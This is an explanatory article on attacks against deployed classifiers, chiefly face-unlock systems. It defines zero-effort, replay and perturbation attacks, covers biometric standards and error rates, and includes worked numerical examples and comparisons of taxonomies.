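# Zero-effort, replay and perturbation attacks on deployed classifiers

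## Classifiers, sensors and what counts as a presentation attack

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a photograph "the owner" or "somebody else", or a road sign "stop" or "give way". Developers usually make one by training a model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) on labelled examples until it classifies most of them correctly. A deployed classifier is a trained model in use. An outsider normally can't change its parameters but can often choose its input. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the system's sensor an input meant to make the classifier decide wrongly, without changing the model. A simple example is holding a photograph of a phone's owner up to the phone's camera.

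Two fields study these attacks. Biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, has had an international standard for the vocabulary since 2016. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models of every kind, covers many of the same attacks but uses different terms.

### From the sensor to the decision

*Biometric Template Security* (Jain, Nandakumar and Nagar, 2008) divides a biometric system into five parts: a sensor, a feature extractor, a template database, a matcher and a decision module. In a phone's face lock, the sensor is the camera. When the owner sets up the lock, the feature extractor, nowadays a neural network, turns a picture of the owner's face into an embedding, a list of numbers used to compare faces. The phone stores this embedding as the owner's template. When somebody later picks up the phone, the camera takes a new picture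 and the same network computes its embedding. The matcher compares this embedding with the template and outputs a score *s*, which is higher the more alike the two are. The decision module unlocks the phone if *s* reaches a fixed threshold *t*.

A face lock can't demand an exact match, as a password check can, because no two pictures of a face give the same numbers. Jain and colleagues illustrate the problem with two impressions of one finger taken on different days. Software marked 33 minutiae (the points where ridges end or fork) in one impression and 26 in the other, and only 16 were common to both. A face lock therefore has to open for any embedding in a region around the template, whoever or whatever was in front of the camera, and every attack on the lock's input is a way of producing an embedding in that region.

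A traffic-sign recogniser in a car starts the same way, with a camera taking a picture and a network extracting features, but there is no claimed identity or template to compare them with. Instead, the network computes a score for each sign on a fixed list, and the system picks the highest. In symbols, the answer for an input *x* is the class *y* that maximises P(*y* | *x*). Designers may add a threshold here too, so that the car ignores a sign it recognises with little confidence.

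Verification, the face lock's task, is a yes-or-no decision about one claimed identity, and the set of identities is open. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) points out that each person who joins a verification system adds a new class, whereas a new photograph of a stop sign is one more example of an existing class. A face lock rejects inputs by default, so the attacker's input has to be close to one particular template. A sign recogniser without a threshold gives every input some label, so the attacker only needs a wrong class to score slightly higher than the right one. In both cases, the target class is the label or identity that the attacker wants.

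### Two error rates and one threshold

Even with no attacker about, a verification system makes two kinds of mistake. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects. Both depend on the threshold:

- FMR(*t*) = comparisons between different people with *s* ≥ *t*, divided by all comparisons between different people
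- FNMR(*t*) = comparisons of people with their own templates with *s* < *t*, divided by all such comparisons

Jain and colleagues attribute false rejections to changes in pose or expression and to dirt on the sensor. They attribute false acceptances mostly to people who look alike, such as twins and siblings.

As *t* rises, the FMR can only fall or stay the same, and the FNMR can only rise or stay the same. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 comparisons between strangers and 1,000 comparisons of owners with their own templates. At a threshold of 0.60, the lock accepts 100 strangers (an FMR of 1 in 1,000) and rejects 10 owners (an FNMR of 1%). At 0.70, it accepts only 10 strangers (an FMR of 1 in 10,000) but rejects 30 owners (an FNMR of 3%). To improve both rates, the developer needs a network that pushes the scores of owners and strangers further apart, because changing the threshold cannot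 improve both.

The acceptable FMR is a matter of policy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tightened its requirement from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 in a draft of its identity guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. That figure applies to a single comparison. An impostor with five independent tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 would get in about once in 2,000 cases. Real tries are not independent, since a stranger's resemblance to the owner carries over from one try to the next, but repetition still helps the impostor. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore require a limit on consecutive failures when a fingerprint or face unlocks a login device.

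The FMR also covers only zero-effort attacks. Adler (2007), in *Biometrics system security*, treats the closely related false accept rate as the measure of how well a system resists "zero-effort" attackers, and adds that more determined attackers may turn to spoofing, the presentation of a fake. Developers compute the FMR from ordinary samples of ordinary people, which do not include printed photographs of the owner. Such a photograph may score well above the threshold because the network is good at recognising the owner.

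### The ISO/IEC definition

*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (ISO/IEC 30107-1, 2023), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the standard definition of a biometric presentation attack: a presentation to the part of the system that captures samples, made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". A presentation without that goal is called a bona fide presentation.

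The definition depends on the presenter's intent, which a camera cannot observe. A traveller wearing a scarf over the chin against the cold and a fugitive wearing the same scarf to avoid recognition can produce the same image, though only the fugitive is attacking. ISO/IEC acknowledge in their notes that presentation attack detection (PAD), the automatic check that separates attacks from bona fide presentations, cannot infer intent, and that a system may be unable to tell an attack from a presentation that merely fails to follow the instructions. The definition also doesn't require success, so a bad photograph that fails to unlock a phone still counts as an attack.

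ISO/IEC distinguish biometric impostors, who want the system to take them for somebody else, from biometric concealers, who want to avoid being recognised. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023), a review for the Alan Turing Institute, divides impostors into those who imitate a specific person and those who try to pass as anyone with access. ISO/IEC use the term "presentation attack instrument" for whatever either kind of attacker presents, including masks, prints, altered fingerprints and dead people's fingers.

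The ISO/IEC series deliberately covers only what a person presents to a properly working sensor. It excludes tampering with the sensor, replacing it, and tapping the line behind it. It also excludes morphing, in which somebody enrols a sample, such as a picture blended from two faces, that will later match more than one person. Part 3, on how laboratories test PAD, has the same limit in the text published by BSI, the British standards body.

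In machine learning, the term "presentation attack" is looser and may cover any input that someone places before a sensor to cause a wrong decision, whether the sensor belongs to a face lock or a car. The nearest common term is evasion, which means altering an input to change the system's response. NIST's example, as SecurityWeek reported it, is confusing lane markings that mislead a self-driving car. An attacker is normally present at a biometric sensor, but someone who paints a false lane marking can be miles away when the car arrives. Presentation attack detection (PAD) for faces can look for signs of life, but this check has no counterpart for road signs because genuine signs are also manufactured objects.

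*AdvGen* (2023), a paper on fooling PAD for faces, says that most research on adversarial attacks assumes the attacker can bypass the sensor and feed a digitally altered image straight into the model. Such results show a weakness in the model, but separate experiments are needed to test whether it survives printing, lighting and a camera. Hafemann and colleagues cite work in which altered images still fooled a classifier after the researchers had printed them and photographed the prints.

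### Eight places to attack

An attacker can also target parts of a biometric system other than the sensor. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) identified eight points of attack in *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength*, a paper on fingerprint systems, and later authors have started from their list.

| Point | Place in the system | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Shows it a fake biometric sample |
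| 2 | Line from sensor to feature extractor | Sends old data again |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Overrides the program so that it outputs chosen features |
| 4 | Line from feature extractor to matcher | Substitutes an artificial set of features |
| 5 | Matcher | Overrides the program so that it outputs a chosen score |
| 6 | Template database | Changes or swaps a stored template |
| 7 | Line from database to matcher | Intercepts the template on its way |
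| 8 | Final decision | Overrules the answer |

Later maps have more points. ISO/IEC's diagram has nine, and a successor by Bartlow and Cukic has twenty. Roberts (2006), who describes the latter in *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, complains that such models become less useful to practitioners as they become more complete. The presentation attack has remained point 1 throughout.

An attacker at points 2 to 8 needs some access to the system's wiring, software or storage, and the defender can respond with encryption, digital signatures and protected hardware. At point 1, as Roberts observes, the attacker needs little or no technical knowledge, and encryption and signatures are of little use because the fake, such as a mask, enters before there is any data to protect.

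Injection, at point 2, is the attack that people most easily confuse with a presentation attack. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft for a separate standard, defines it as replacing the captured sample with another one before feature extraction. Suppose an attacker has a stolen video of a bank customer. Playing the video on a tablet in front of the bank's camera is a presentation attack. Feeding the same file through a virtual webcam (software that the computer treats as a camera) during the bank's identity check in a web browser is an injection attack. The injected copy never passes through a lens, so it shows none of the glare, screen texture or tablet edge that might have given it away.

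The distinction matters more now that banks and governments check identities remotely, on devices the customer controls. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported in July 2026 that Revision 4 of NIST's guidelines adds requirements for detecting injection. The word "replay" is ambiguous here, since Ratha and colleagues' point 2 is a replay of old data behind the sensor, while Maple and colleagues use "video replay" for a screen held up to the camera. Only the second is a presentation attack.

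Poisoning happens earlier than a presentation attack. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) distinguishes causative attacks, which interfere with learning, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a classifier that has already learned. Slipping mislabelled faces into the training data is a causative attack, and the classifier is compromised before anyone uses it. Presentation attacks are exploratory. The distinction is less clear in adaptive systems, which update their templates from samples they have accepted. Hafemann and colleagues list the update rule as a separate point of attack, because an impostor who gets in may also shift the template, and the next attempt is then made against a changed system.

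Changing the model or the program around it is a different kind of attack. Jain and colleagues describe Trojan-horse attacks, in which the attacker modifies a module so that it always outputs what the attacker wants, largely regardless of the input. Authors differ on where evasion belongs. Maple and colleagues class it with poisoning as an attack on the model, but they discuss a printed sticker, worn on the head to defeat face recognition, under presentation attacks. They group attacks by what is disturbed. Grouping them by what the attacker has to alter would put the sticker and most evasion together, because neither requires changing the model.

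### What the attacker knows

Attackers who can change only the input differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, but cannot change them. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (2019) divides black-box attacks into query-based attacks and zero-query attacks, in which the attacker has a few test samples but no access to the deployed model.

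Hafemann and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a set. For an attacker with perfect knowledge, the set is (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the feature space, f the training algorithm and w the parameters. An attacker without D and w can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it and develop the attack against that model. This often succeeds because inputs that fool one network tend to fool others, which is called transferability. In Hafemann and colleagues' experiments on handwritten signatures, however, transfer fell sharply when the surrogate network was trained on signatures from a different set of people.

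How much an attacker can learn from a black-box classifier depends on its design. A face lock reveals only whether each attempt opened it, and it stops accepting attempts after a few failures. An online service that returns a similarity score with each request reveals much more, because the attacker can see whether a change to the input helped.

Knowledge of the model is also separate from knowledge of the victim, so Hafemann and colleagues record whether the attacker has samples from the person under attack. For the crudest methods, only knowledge of the victim matters. According to Maple and colleagues, a printout attack requires a picture of the victim and a good printer, and the attacker need not know that a neural network is involved.

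The origin of the input is a more basic way to sort presentation attacks than the attacker's knowledge. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026), a study of systems that identify people by recordings of their neural signals, distinguishes three cases: another person's recording that the system accepts unaltered, a replay of the victim's own recording, and a recording altered to pass as somebody else's. The same three cases arise with faces, voices and road signs. A zero-effort attack uses an unmodified sample from a class other than the target, and succeeds only if the classifier errs on it. A replay attack uses a stolen sample of the target class, or an artefact that reproduces its features, such as a print, a mask or a voice recording. A perturbation attack uses a sample that the attacker has altered to change the classifier's decision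 while an observer still recognises the original class.

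## Three classes of attack, defined by where the input comes from

Let p(*x* | *y*) be the distribution of inputs that class *y* normally produces. For a phone's face lock, this covers all the pictures its camera might take of person *y*, in every light and pose. Let *k* be the target class, here the phone's owner, and let *s*(*x*) be the score of picture *x* against the owner's template. The lock opens when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The attacker can choose only the input, so attacks differ in which distribution the sample comes from and what happens to it before it reaches the classifier.

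### The definitions

In a zero-effort attack, *x* comes from p(*x* | *y*) for some class *y* other than *k*, and the attacker presents it unaltered. A stranger who picks up a phone and looks into its camera is making such an attack. *NeuroIDBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that recognise people by their brainwaves, similarly defines it as one in which attackers use their own biometric data and no technique for mimicking anyone else's. The attackers need only access to the sensor.

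Zero-effort attacks exploit overlap between the classes. Some pictures of other people score as high against the owner's template as the owner's own pictures do. If the impostors resemble the people in the developer's test, the success rate is the FMR at threshold *t*. That condition matters because earlier exposure to an attacker's data can change how well the system rejects them. *NeuroIDBench* therefore separates known attackers, whose data the system has already processed (usually in training), from unknown ones. The name "zero-effort" describes the sample, so somebody who spends months looking for a double, or who tries a thousand phones, is still making zero-effort attacks as long as nobody alters the sample.

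In a replay attack, the attacker starts from a sample of p(*x* | *k*), the target's own distribution, or builds an artefact that reproduces its features. The classifier then receives C(*x*), where the recapture channel C is everything that happens to the sample between the original and its second capture, such as printing, screen glare or loudspeaker hiss. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, use "channel effects" for the changes that a sensor and its transmission line impose on any signal. A genuine user's face undergoes these changes once, whereas a printed face has already been through one camera and a printer before the lock's camera takes its picture.

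The attacker needs data from the victim. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) distinguishes impostors who use this data directly from those who use it to make a fake, and the definition covers both. The data is often easy to get. Jain and colleagues use the term "biometric overtness" to mean that an attacker can collect a person's traits covertly, for example by lifting a fingerprint from a surface to make a gummy finger.

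Replay works because the matcher's score *s*(*x*) depends only on the picture, not on whether a living owner is in front of the camera. Tapal and Bagley point out that a replayed brainwave recording already matches the victim's template, so the attacker only has to get past checks that the signal is live or fresh.

In a perturbation attack, *x* again comes from p(*x* | *y*) with *y* ≠ *k*, but the attacker presents *x* + δ, with δ chosen so that *s*(*x* + δ) ≥ *t*. The definition also requires that O(*x* + δ) = *y*, where O(*x*) is the class that an observer assigns to *x*. Without this condition, any disguise would qualify, including a mask so good that the observer also mistakes the wearer for the owner, and such a mask is an artefact of the target.

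*A Deep, Information-theoretic Framework for Robust Biometric Recognition* (2019) states the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Among all the inputs that the classifier treats like a sample of the other class, the attacker looks for the one at the smallest distance d from the original:

minimise d(*x*′, *x*) subject to f(*x*′) = f(*x*ₖ)

Here f is the classifier and *x*ₖ is a sample of the target class. The paper mainly takes d to be the ordinary straight-line distance, and it counts a classifier as vulnerable if the smallest distance is small. This distance replaces an observer's judgment of similarity and is easy to compute, but people don't judge similarity that way. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values and leave it looking the same.

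The observer may be a person or a program. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), written with self-driving cars in mind, lists four meanings of "imperceptible". People may miss a change because it is small by some numerical measure, or because it is unremarkable in another way, as a slight rotation is. They may also see nothing odd in the system's output, for instance when the car's picture of the street is missing a pedestrian but still looks plausible. A program that screens inputs may also fail to flag the change.

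Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, borrow a stricter tool from cryptography, the distinguisher. This is a function D that tries to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for ordinary ones. In their definition, inputs are indistinguishable if D outputs 1 equally often on both kinds:

| Pr[D(*x*) = 1 for adversarial *x*] − Pr[D(*x*) = 1 for ordinary *x*] | = 0

They concede that this is too much to demand in practice and add a looser version. The distinguisher checks for signs of tampering, while the condition O(*x* + δ) = *y* concerns only what the input appears to be. A stop sign with a few stickers on it fails the distinguisher's test because drivers can see the stickers, but it meets the condition because they still see a stop sign.

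To choose δ, the attacker needs to know which changes raise the score, and may learn this from the model itself, a surrogate model or the system's responses. The attack exploits the classifier's sensitivity to small changes that matter little or not at all to the observer.

The classifier's mistake also differs from class to class. Accepting a stranger's face as the owner's is a recognition error, whether or not the stranger has altered the picture. When the system accepts a photograph of the owner, the matcher has identified the face correctly, but the system has wrongly inferred that the owner is present. Definitions from machine learning therefore fit replay badly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call an input adversarial if somebody crafted it to make a model give an incorrect answer. This definition excludes a replayed photograph, because "the owner" is its correct label, and a stranger's own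 unaltered face, because nobody crafted it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader reading, in which it matters that an adversary supplied the input, not that the input itself is special. That reading covers all three classes if "mistake" refers to the whole system's decision.

### One score, three attacks

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a classifier far simpler than a real face network. It takes pictures of 10,000 pixels. The developer has standardised each pixel by subtracting its average over many people's pictures and dividing by its standard deviation, and the pixels vary independently of one another. The score is a weighted sum:

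*s* = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the threshold is 3.7.

In strangers' pictures, every pixel has mean 0, so the score also has mean 0. Its variance is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so its standard deviation is 1. In the owner's pictures, each pixel is on average 0.06 higher where its weight is positive and 0.06 lower where its weight is negative. This difference is too small to identify the owner from any single pixel, but each pixel raises the score by an average of 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006, and all 10,000 together raise it by 6. Genuine scores therefore have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and the lock rejects the owner about 1.1% of the time.

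A stranger making a zero-effort attack needs a score at least 3.7 standard deviations above the strangers' average to succeed. If the scores follow a normal curve, this happens about once in 9,300 tries.

For the replay, suppose that recapture keeps 80% of the picture's contrast and adds some noise *n*, so that C(*x*) = 0.8*x* + 0.6*n*. The spread of the scores stays at 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while their mean falls from 6 to 4.8. That is still 1.1 standard deviations above the threshold, so the replay succeeds about 86% of the time. The success rate depends heavily on the stolen picture. One that would score 6 without recapture is accepted 97% of the time after it, while one that would score 4 is accepted only 20% of the time. Replays would do no better than strangers only if the channel removed all information about the owner.

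In a perturbation attack on a stranger's picture that scores exactly 0, the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.037 and lowers every other pixel by the same amount. The change to each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.037 = 0.00037 to the score, which brings the total to the threshold of 3.7. If a pixel's standard deviation is 50 of the 256 grey levels, a change of 0.037 is about two levels. Half of all strangers score above 0 before the attack, so the same change lets in half of them, and a change of 0.05 lets in 90%.

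Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker moves each pixel up or down by 0.037 with equal probability, the contributions nearly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.037. The aimed change moves the score 100 times as far. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the picture. With only 100 pixels, and weights of 0.1 to keep the spread at 1, the attacker would have to move each pixel by 0.37 for the same effect.

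The perturbation's effect depends on how many of the weights' signs the attacker gets right. If all are right, the attack needs a change of 0.037 per pixel. If 90% are right, the wrong signs cancel part of the effect, and the required change rises to 0.046. At 60% it is 0.185, and random guessing gains nothing on average. A surrogate model helps to the extent that the signs of its weights match the target's.

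The example assumes that the observer is a person who recognises faces by a few large features and ignores a faint shift across thousands of pixels. A statistician with the same 10,000 numbers and the weights would see that the shift matters, because a shift of 0.06 per pixel is all that separates the owner's pictures from other people's in this model. The example also treats the classifier as a single weighted sum. A real network is more complicated, but it often behaves much like a weighted sum over a small enough change.

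The developer can respond by raising the threshold or improving recognition. The next table gives the results for a threshold of 4.5, and for a threshold of 5.0 with a better camera that raises the owner's average score to 8. Recapture still keeps 80% of the contrast.

| | Threshold 3.7 | Threshold 4.5 | Better camera, threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner accepted | 98.9% | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| Zero-effort success | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 3.5 million |
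| Replay success | 86% | 62% | 92% |
| Change per pixel that lifts a score of 0 to the threshold | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

With the better camera, strangers get in almost 400 times less often. Replays get in more often, because a system that recognises the owner more reliably also recognises the owner's photograph more reliably. The perturbation has to be about a third larger, but would probably remain invisible. A low FMR is therefore no evidence about the other two attacks. A PAD check that caught 19 in 20 replays, regardless of their scores, would cut their success at the original threshold from 86% to about 4%. It would not stop strangers, because their input is live and genuine.

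Testers of real systems separate the scores in the same way. *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021) tests a face recogniser and a speaker recogniser by replaying people's faces on a display and their voices through a loudspeaker. It plots separate score distributions for genuine users, zero-effort impostors and replays, and reports the error rate for replays on its own, as the impostor attack presentation match rate.

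### Why the zero-effort rate has to come first

Tapal and Bagley show what can go wrong when an experimenter reports only a perturbation attack. Their study uses EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The software measures how strongly the signals at different electrodes rise and fall together and compares that pattern with each user's stored average. They set the threshold so that the system would reject about 10% of genuine recordings. Their attack program starts from another person's recording and picks among eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or mixing one channel into another. It learns only from whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt.

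On recordings of people at rest, the classifier accepted 76% to 86% of altered samples and 81% to 90% of unmodified ones. Tapal and Bagley call the difference between the two rates the "attacker lift". At rest it was between −3.4 and −5.4 percentage points, because the program always had to alter the recording and the changes slightly lowered the acceptance rate overall. A real attacker would have left the recording alone. Both rates were high because the brain signals of different people at rest are too similar for this method to tell them apart.

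The alterations did increase acceptance for recordings of people watching a rapid series of images. In two datasets, the system accepted 10.3% and 11.1% of unmodified impostor recordings, and the alterations added only 3.2 and 5.1 percentage points. When people imagined moving their hands, acceptance was low with or without alterations. It was zero in one dataset, and in the other it was 7.4% for unmodified recordings and 5.4% for altered ones.

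The resting recordings support treating overlap and sensitivity as separate weaknesses. The system accepted most strangers when their recordings were unmodified, but none after random noise was added. The region of accepted inputs was therefore wide in the directions in which people naturally differ and narrow in others, which a single acceptance rate would have hidden.

Tapal and Bagley describe replaying a victim's own recording as a separate type of attack, which they did not test. Their wording can mislead, because they sometimes write that an impostor "replays" an unaltered stolen recording when it belongs to someone other than the target, which is a zero-effort attack when classified by the input's origin.

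### Where the terms come from

The three-way division has no known founding paper. Biometrics supplied "zero-effort" and spoofing, and adversarial machine learning supplied perturbation.

Biometrics has long separated ordinary error from deliberate attack. Mansfield and Wayman's guide covers only error rates and speed. It lists vulnerability and security among the "possibly more important" kinds of testing it leaves out. In the guide, an impostor is anyone who makes a false claim of identity. Adler similarly distinguishes "zero-effort" attackers from spoofers. Jain and colleagues go further and list the zero-effort attack under "intrinsic failure", together with the false rejection of genuine users, because it can happen without any effort by an adversary. They put gummy fingers under their other main heading, adversary attacks.

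The vocabulary took some time to settle. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, replaced the term "Active Impostor Attempt" with "Zero-Effort Impostor Attempt" in April 2017, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

Perturbation became prominent through computer vision. Gilmer and colleagues trace the interest in small changes to Szegedy and colleagues, who slightly altered the pixels of images that a leading network had classified correctly. The network then gave a different label, although people typically saw no difference. This gap between human and machine perception surprised researchers. Much of the later work presented the effect as a security problem.

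Biometrics researchers then began to treat adversarial examples as a new threat to systems they already knew. In 2019, Hafemann and colleagues called them an "emerging issue" for signature verification. *Biometrics* (2021) still discusses them separately from presentation attack detection, as attacks on the feature extractor. It explains that most of this work concerned faces because face systems mostly use deep networks, whereas fingerprint and iris systems relied mainly on hand-designed features, which people assumed were safe. It also reports successful attacks on iris matchers, so that assumption was too optimistic.

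Tapal and Bagley come closest to covering the three classes together, but their list of attack types differs: impersonation with another person's recording, replay of the victim's recording, and falsification of a mental state, in which the attacker makes a recording misrepresent what was going on in the victim's mind. They use the zero-effort rate as the baseline for impersonation and don't list zero-effort attacks as a separate type.

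### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the rules allow the attacker to do. They describe five settings, roughly from the tightest to the loosest:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an ordinary sample and may make only changes that no human can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an ordinary sample and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing, such as the same person.
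- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may produce any input that a human would take for a real one.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may produce any input that carries a certain content, such as malicious software that still works.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may produce anything at all.

What an attacker gains from hiding a change depends on the setting. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropped edges or a film of a television screen, so the attacker gains nothing by making the changes invisible, but the fight has to stay watchable. In another example, a hidden command in a television advertisement operates a voice assistant, and hiding the command matters only if somebody in the room might become suspicious. Sorting attacks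 by the origin of the input doesn't capture these differences, because it requires an observer for a perturbation attack but doesn't specify whether that observer is a guard, an accomplice or nobody in particular.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask where the attacker's starting sample comes from and whether the attacker can choose it. This is close to sorting by origin, but they use the answer differently. In their example, a person wears make-up or a mask as a disguise, and the undisguised face matters as a starting point only if the defender has seen it. Otherwise the attacker can look like anyone, as long as the mask goes unnoticed. By the same reasoning, a thief alone with a stolen phone gains nothing by keeping a perturbation small, and a photograph of the owner might work just as well.

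Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defending against small perturbations had studied games with no connection to a specific security concern. This criticism affects how much weight perturbation attacks deserve in a given application, but they remain a distinct class. In the unconstrained setting, by contrast, an attacker may present a photograph of the owner, the thief's own face or a meaningless pattern that happens to score highly. Each calls for a different repair, which a defender couldn't tell from the setting alone.

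Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg (2020), in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, classify attackers rather than inputs, by capability and effort. Capability ranges from an ordinary user, through a developer who knows how the system works, to an insider who may hold its cryptographic keys. Effort ranges from one person's resources, through an organisation's, to a state's. Combining the two scales gives four classes: zero effort, minimal effort, advanced effort and guaranteed success. The zero-effort class includes no malicious adversaries, only people such as a curious colleague or a stranger who finds a phone. A minimal-effort attacker targets a particular victim but has no special skill, and one example in the paper is replaying a voice.

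This scheme shows how much effort an attack takes, which the origin of the input does not reveal. For example, Mayrhofer and colleagues rate two experiments in which people imitated somebody's walk to fool a phone's motion sensors. They rate the one in which ordinary test subjects imitated one another as minimal effort, and the one that employed professional actors as advanced. A system that withstands the test subjects may well fail against the actors. The scheme also shows how little many designers had tested, since most of the work on biometric login that Mayrhofer and colleagues surveyed included no attack scenario and showed only that a method could work on a small number of people. But effort is a poor guide to choosing a defense. The advanced class includes both fake iris images and manipulated face images, so a developer who knows only that the attacker is "advanced" can't tell whether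 to check for live eyes or to make the network less sensitive.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* describes an attack by the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to get something past the classifier, make it unusable for legitimate users, or extract private information from it, for example by querying a biometric system until the answers reveal a user's trait. Sorting attacks by where the input comes from leaves out the last goal, since an attacker seeking information may not care which inputs the system accepts. It also leaves out the adversary's knowledge, although the worked example showed that a perturbation depends heavily on it.

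The same work models an attack as a change in the data the classifier receives. It writes the distribution of the data as p(*Y*) p(*X* | *Y*), where p(*Y*) is how often each class turns up and p(*X* | *Y*) is what its samples look like. In the worked example, a wave of zero-effort attackers changes only p(*Y*). More impostors arrive, each with the same 1 in 9,300 chance of being accepted, so 93 attempts a day produce one false acceptance about every 100 days, and 9,300 attempts a day produce about one daily. Replay and perturbation change p(*X* | *Y*) for the impostors. Replay moves their average score from 0 to 4.8, and a change of 0.037 per pixel moves it to 3.7. Judged by score alone, these two attacks differ only in how far they move the average. Only the source of the sample shows that a liveness check might stop the photograph but would pass a living person.

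*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) also divides attacks into three classes. Spoof attacks use physical artefacts, such as 3D masks, eyeglasses and replayed videos. Adversarial perturbation attacks add imperceptible noise to the picture. Digital manipulation attacks use generative models to produce photo-realistic faces that are entirely or partly artificial. These classes are defined by how the attacker produces the input, so none of them covers a stranger who presents their own unaltered face.

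The next table applies four of the schemes to the same attacks on a face recognition system.

| Attack | By origin | Gilmer and colleagues | Mayrhofer and colleagues | Kilany and Mahfouz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger tries a found phone with their own face | Zero-effort | Unconstrained | Zero effort | No category |
| A colleague holds up a photograph of the owner, unobserved | Replay | Unconstrained | Minimal effort | Spoof |
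| A specialist makes a lifelike mask for a guarded gate | Replay | Non-suspicious | Advanced effort | Spoof |
| An attacker feeds in their own photograph with faint computed noise | Perturbation | Indistinguishable | Advanced effort | Adversarial perturbation |
| An attacker wears glasses with a computed pattern | Perturbation | Content-preserving | Advanced effort | Spoof |

The glasses are classified differently depending on whether attacks are grouped by how they are made or by where the input comes from. Kilany and Mahfouz group eyeglasses with masks because both are physical objects, which is useful for deciding whether an attack will still work through a camera. But the two exploit different weaknesses. A mask reproduces the owner's features and may be detectable as silicone. The person wearing the glasses is alive and still recognisable to an observer, so a check for signs of life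 has little to detect, and the developer has to address the network's sensitivity to the pattern.

Kilany and Mahfouz put generated videos of the owner in a separate category, digital manipulation, which helps a defender who is looking for the traces that generative models leave and a printed photograph lacks. Classified by origin, the video belongs with the photograph, because both are artefacts with the owner's features and the matcher accepts both for the same reason.

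## Zero-effort attacks: unmodified inputs accepted by chance

The false match rate (FMR) is the success rate of a single zero-effort attempt if the people in the developer's test represent the whole population, as Paik and Hwang (2026) point out in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*.

That condition is hard to meet, because a test that pairs people at random will almost never pair an owner with a brother, though brothers have better access to the phone than most people. The FMR also depends on the images. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting and sharpness within which a recogniser works as expected. Outside it, strangers match more often. The FMR rises as the head turns away from the camera, and a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against somebody else's. An impostor who presents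 a poor view of their own unaltered face may therefore be accepted at a higher rate than the published FMR.

### Repeated attempts and large galleries

If every attempt is independent of the others and succeeds with probability FMR, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − FMR)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − FMR)ⁿ

The same formula applies to identification, in which the system compares one face with every enrolled person's, but *n* is the number of enrolled people instead of the number of tries. An office door that opens for any employee works this way, so an intruder can get in by being mistaken for any of them.

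| Comparisons | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | FMR of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% |

An FMR of 1 in 10,000 is respectable for a phone that allows five tries. At a door with 10,000 enrolled employees, it would let in most strangers on their first visit. Paik and Hwang turn the formula round to find the largest gallery a system can handle. If ξ is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm per search, and ρ the chance that the intruder matches any one enrolled person, then the number of people *N* must satisfy

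N ≤ (1/ρ) × ln(1/(1 − ξ))

With ρ at 1 in 10,000 and ξ at 1%, the limit is about 100 people.

Some search programs do not work by comparing the face with each template in turn and sorting the results. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on how error rates differ between groups of people, warns that the formula does not apply to these programs, whose false alarms testers have to measure separately.

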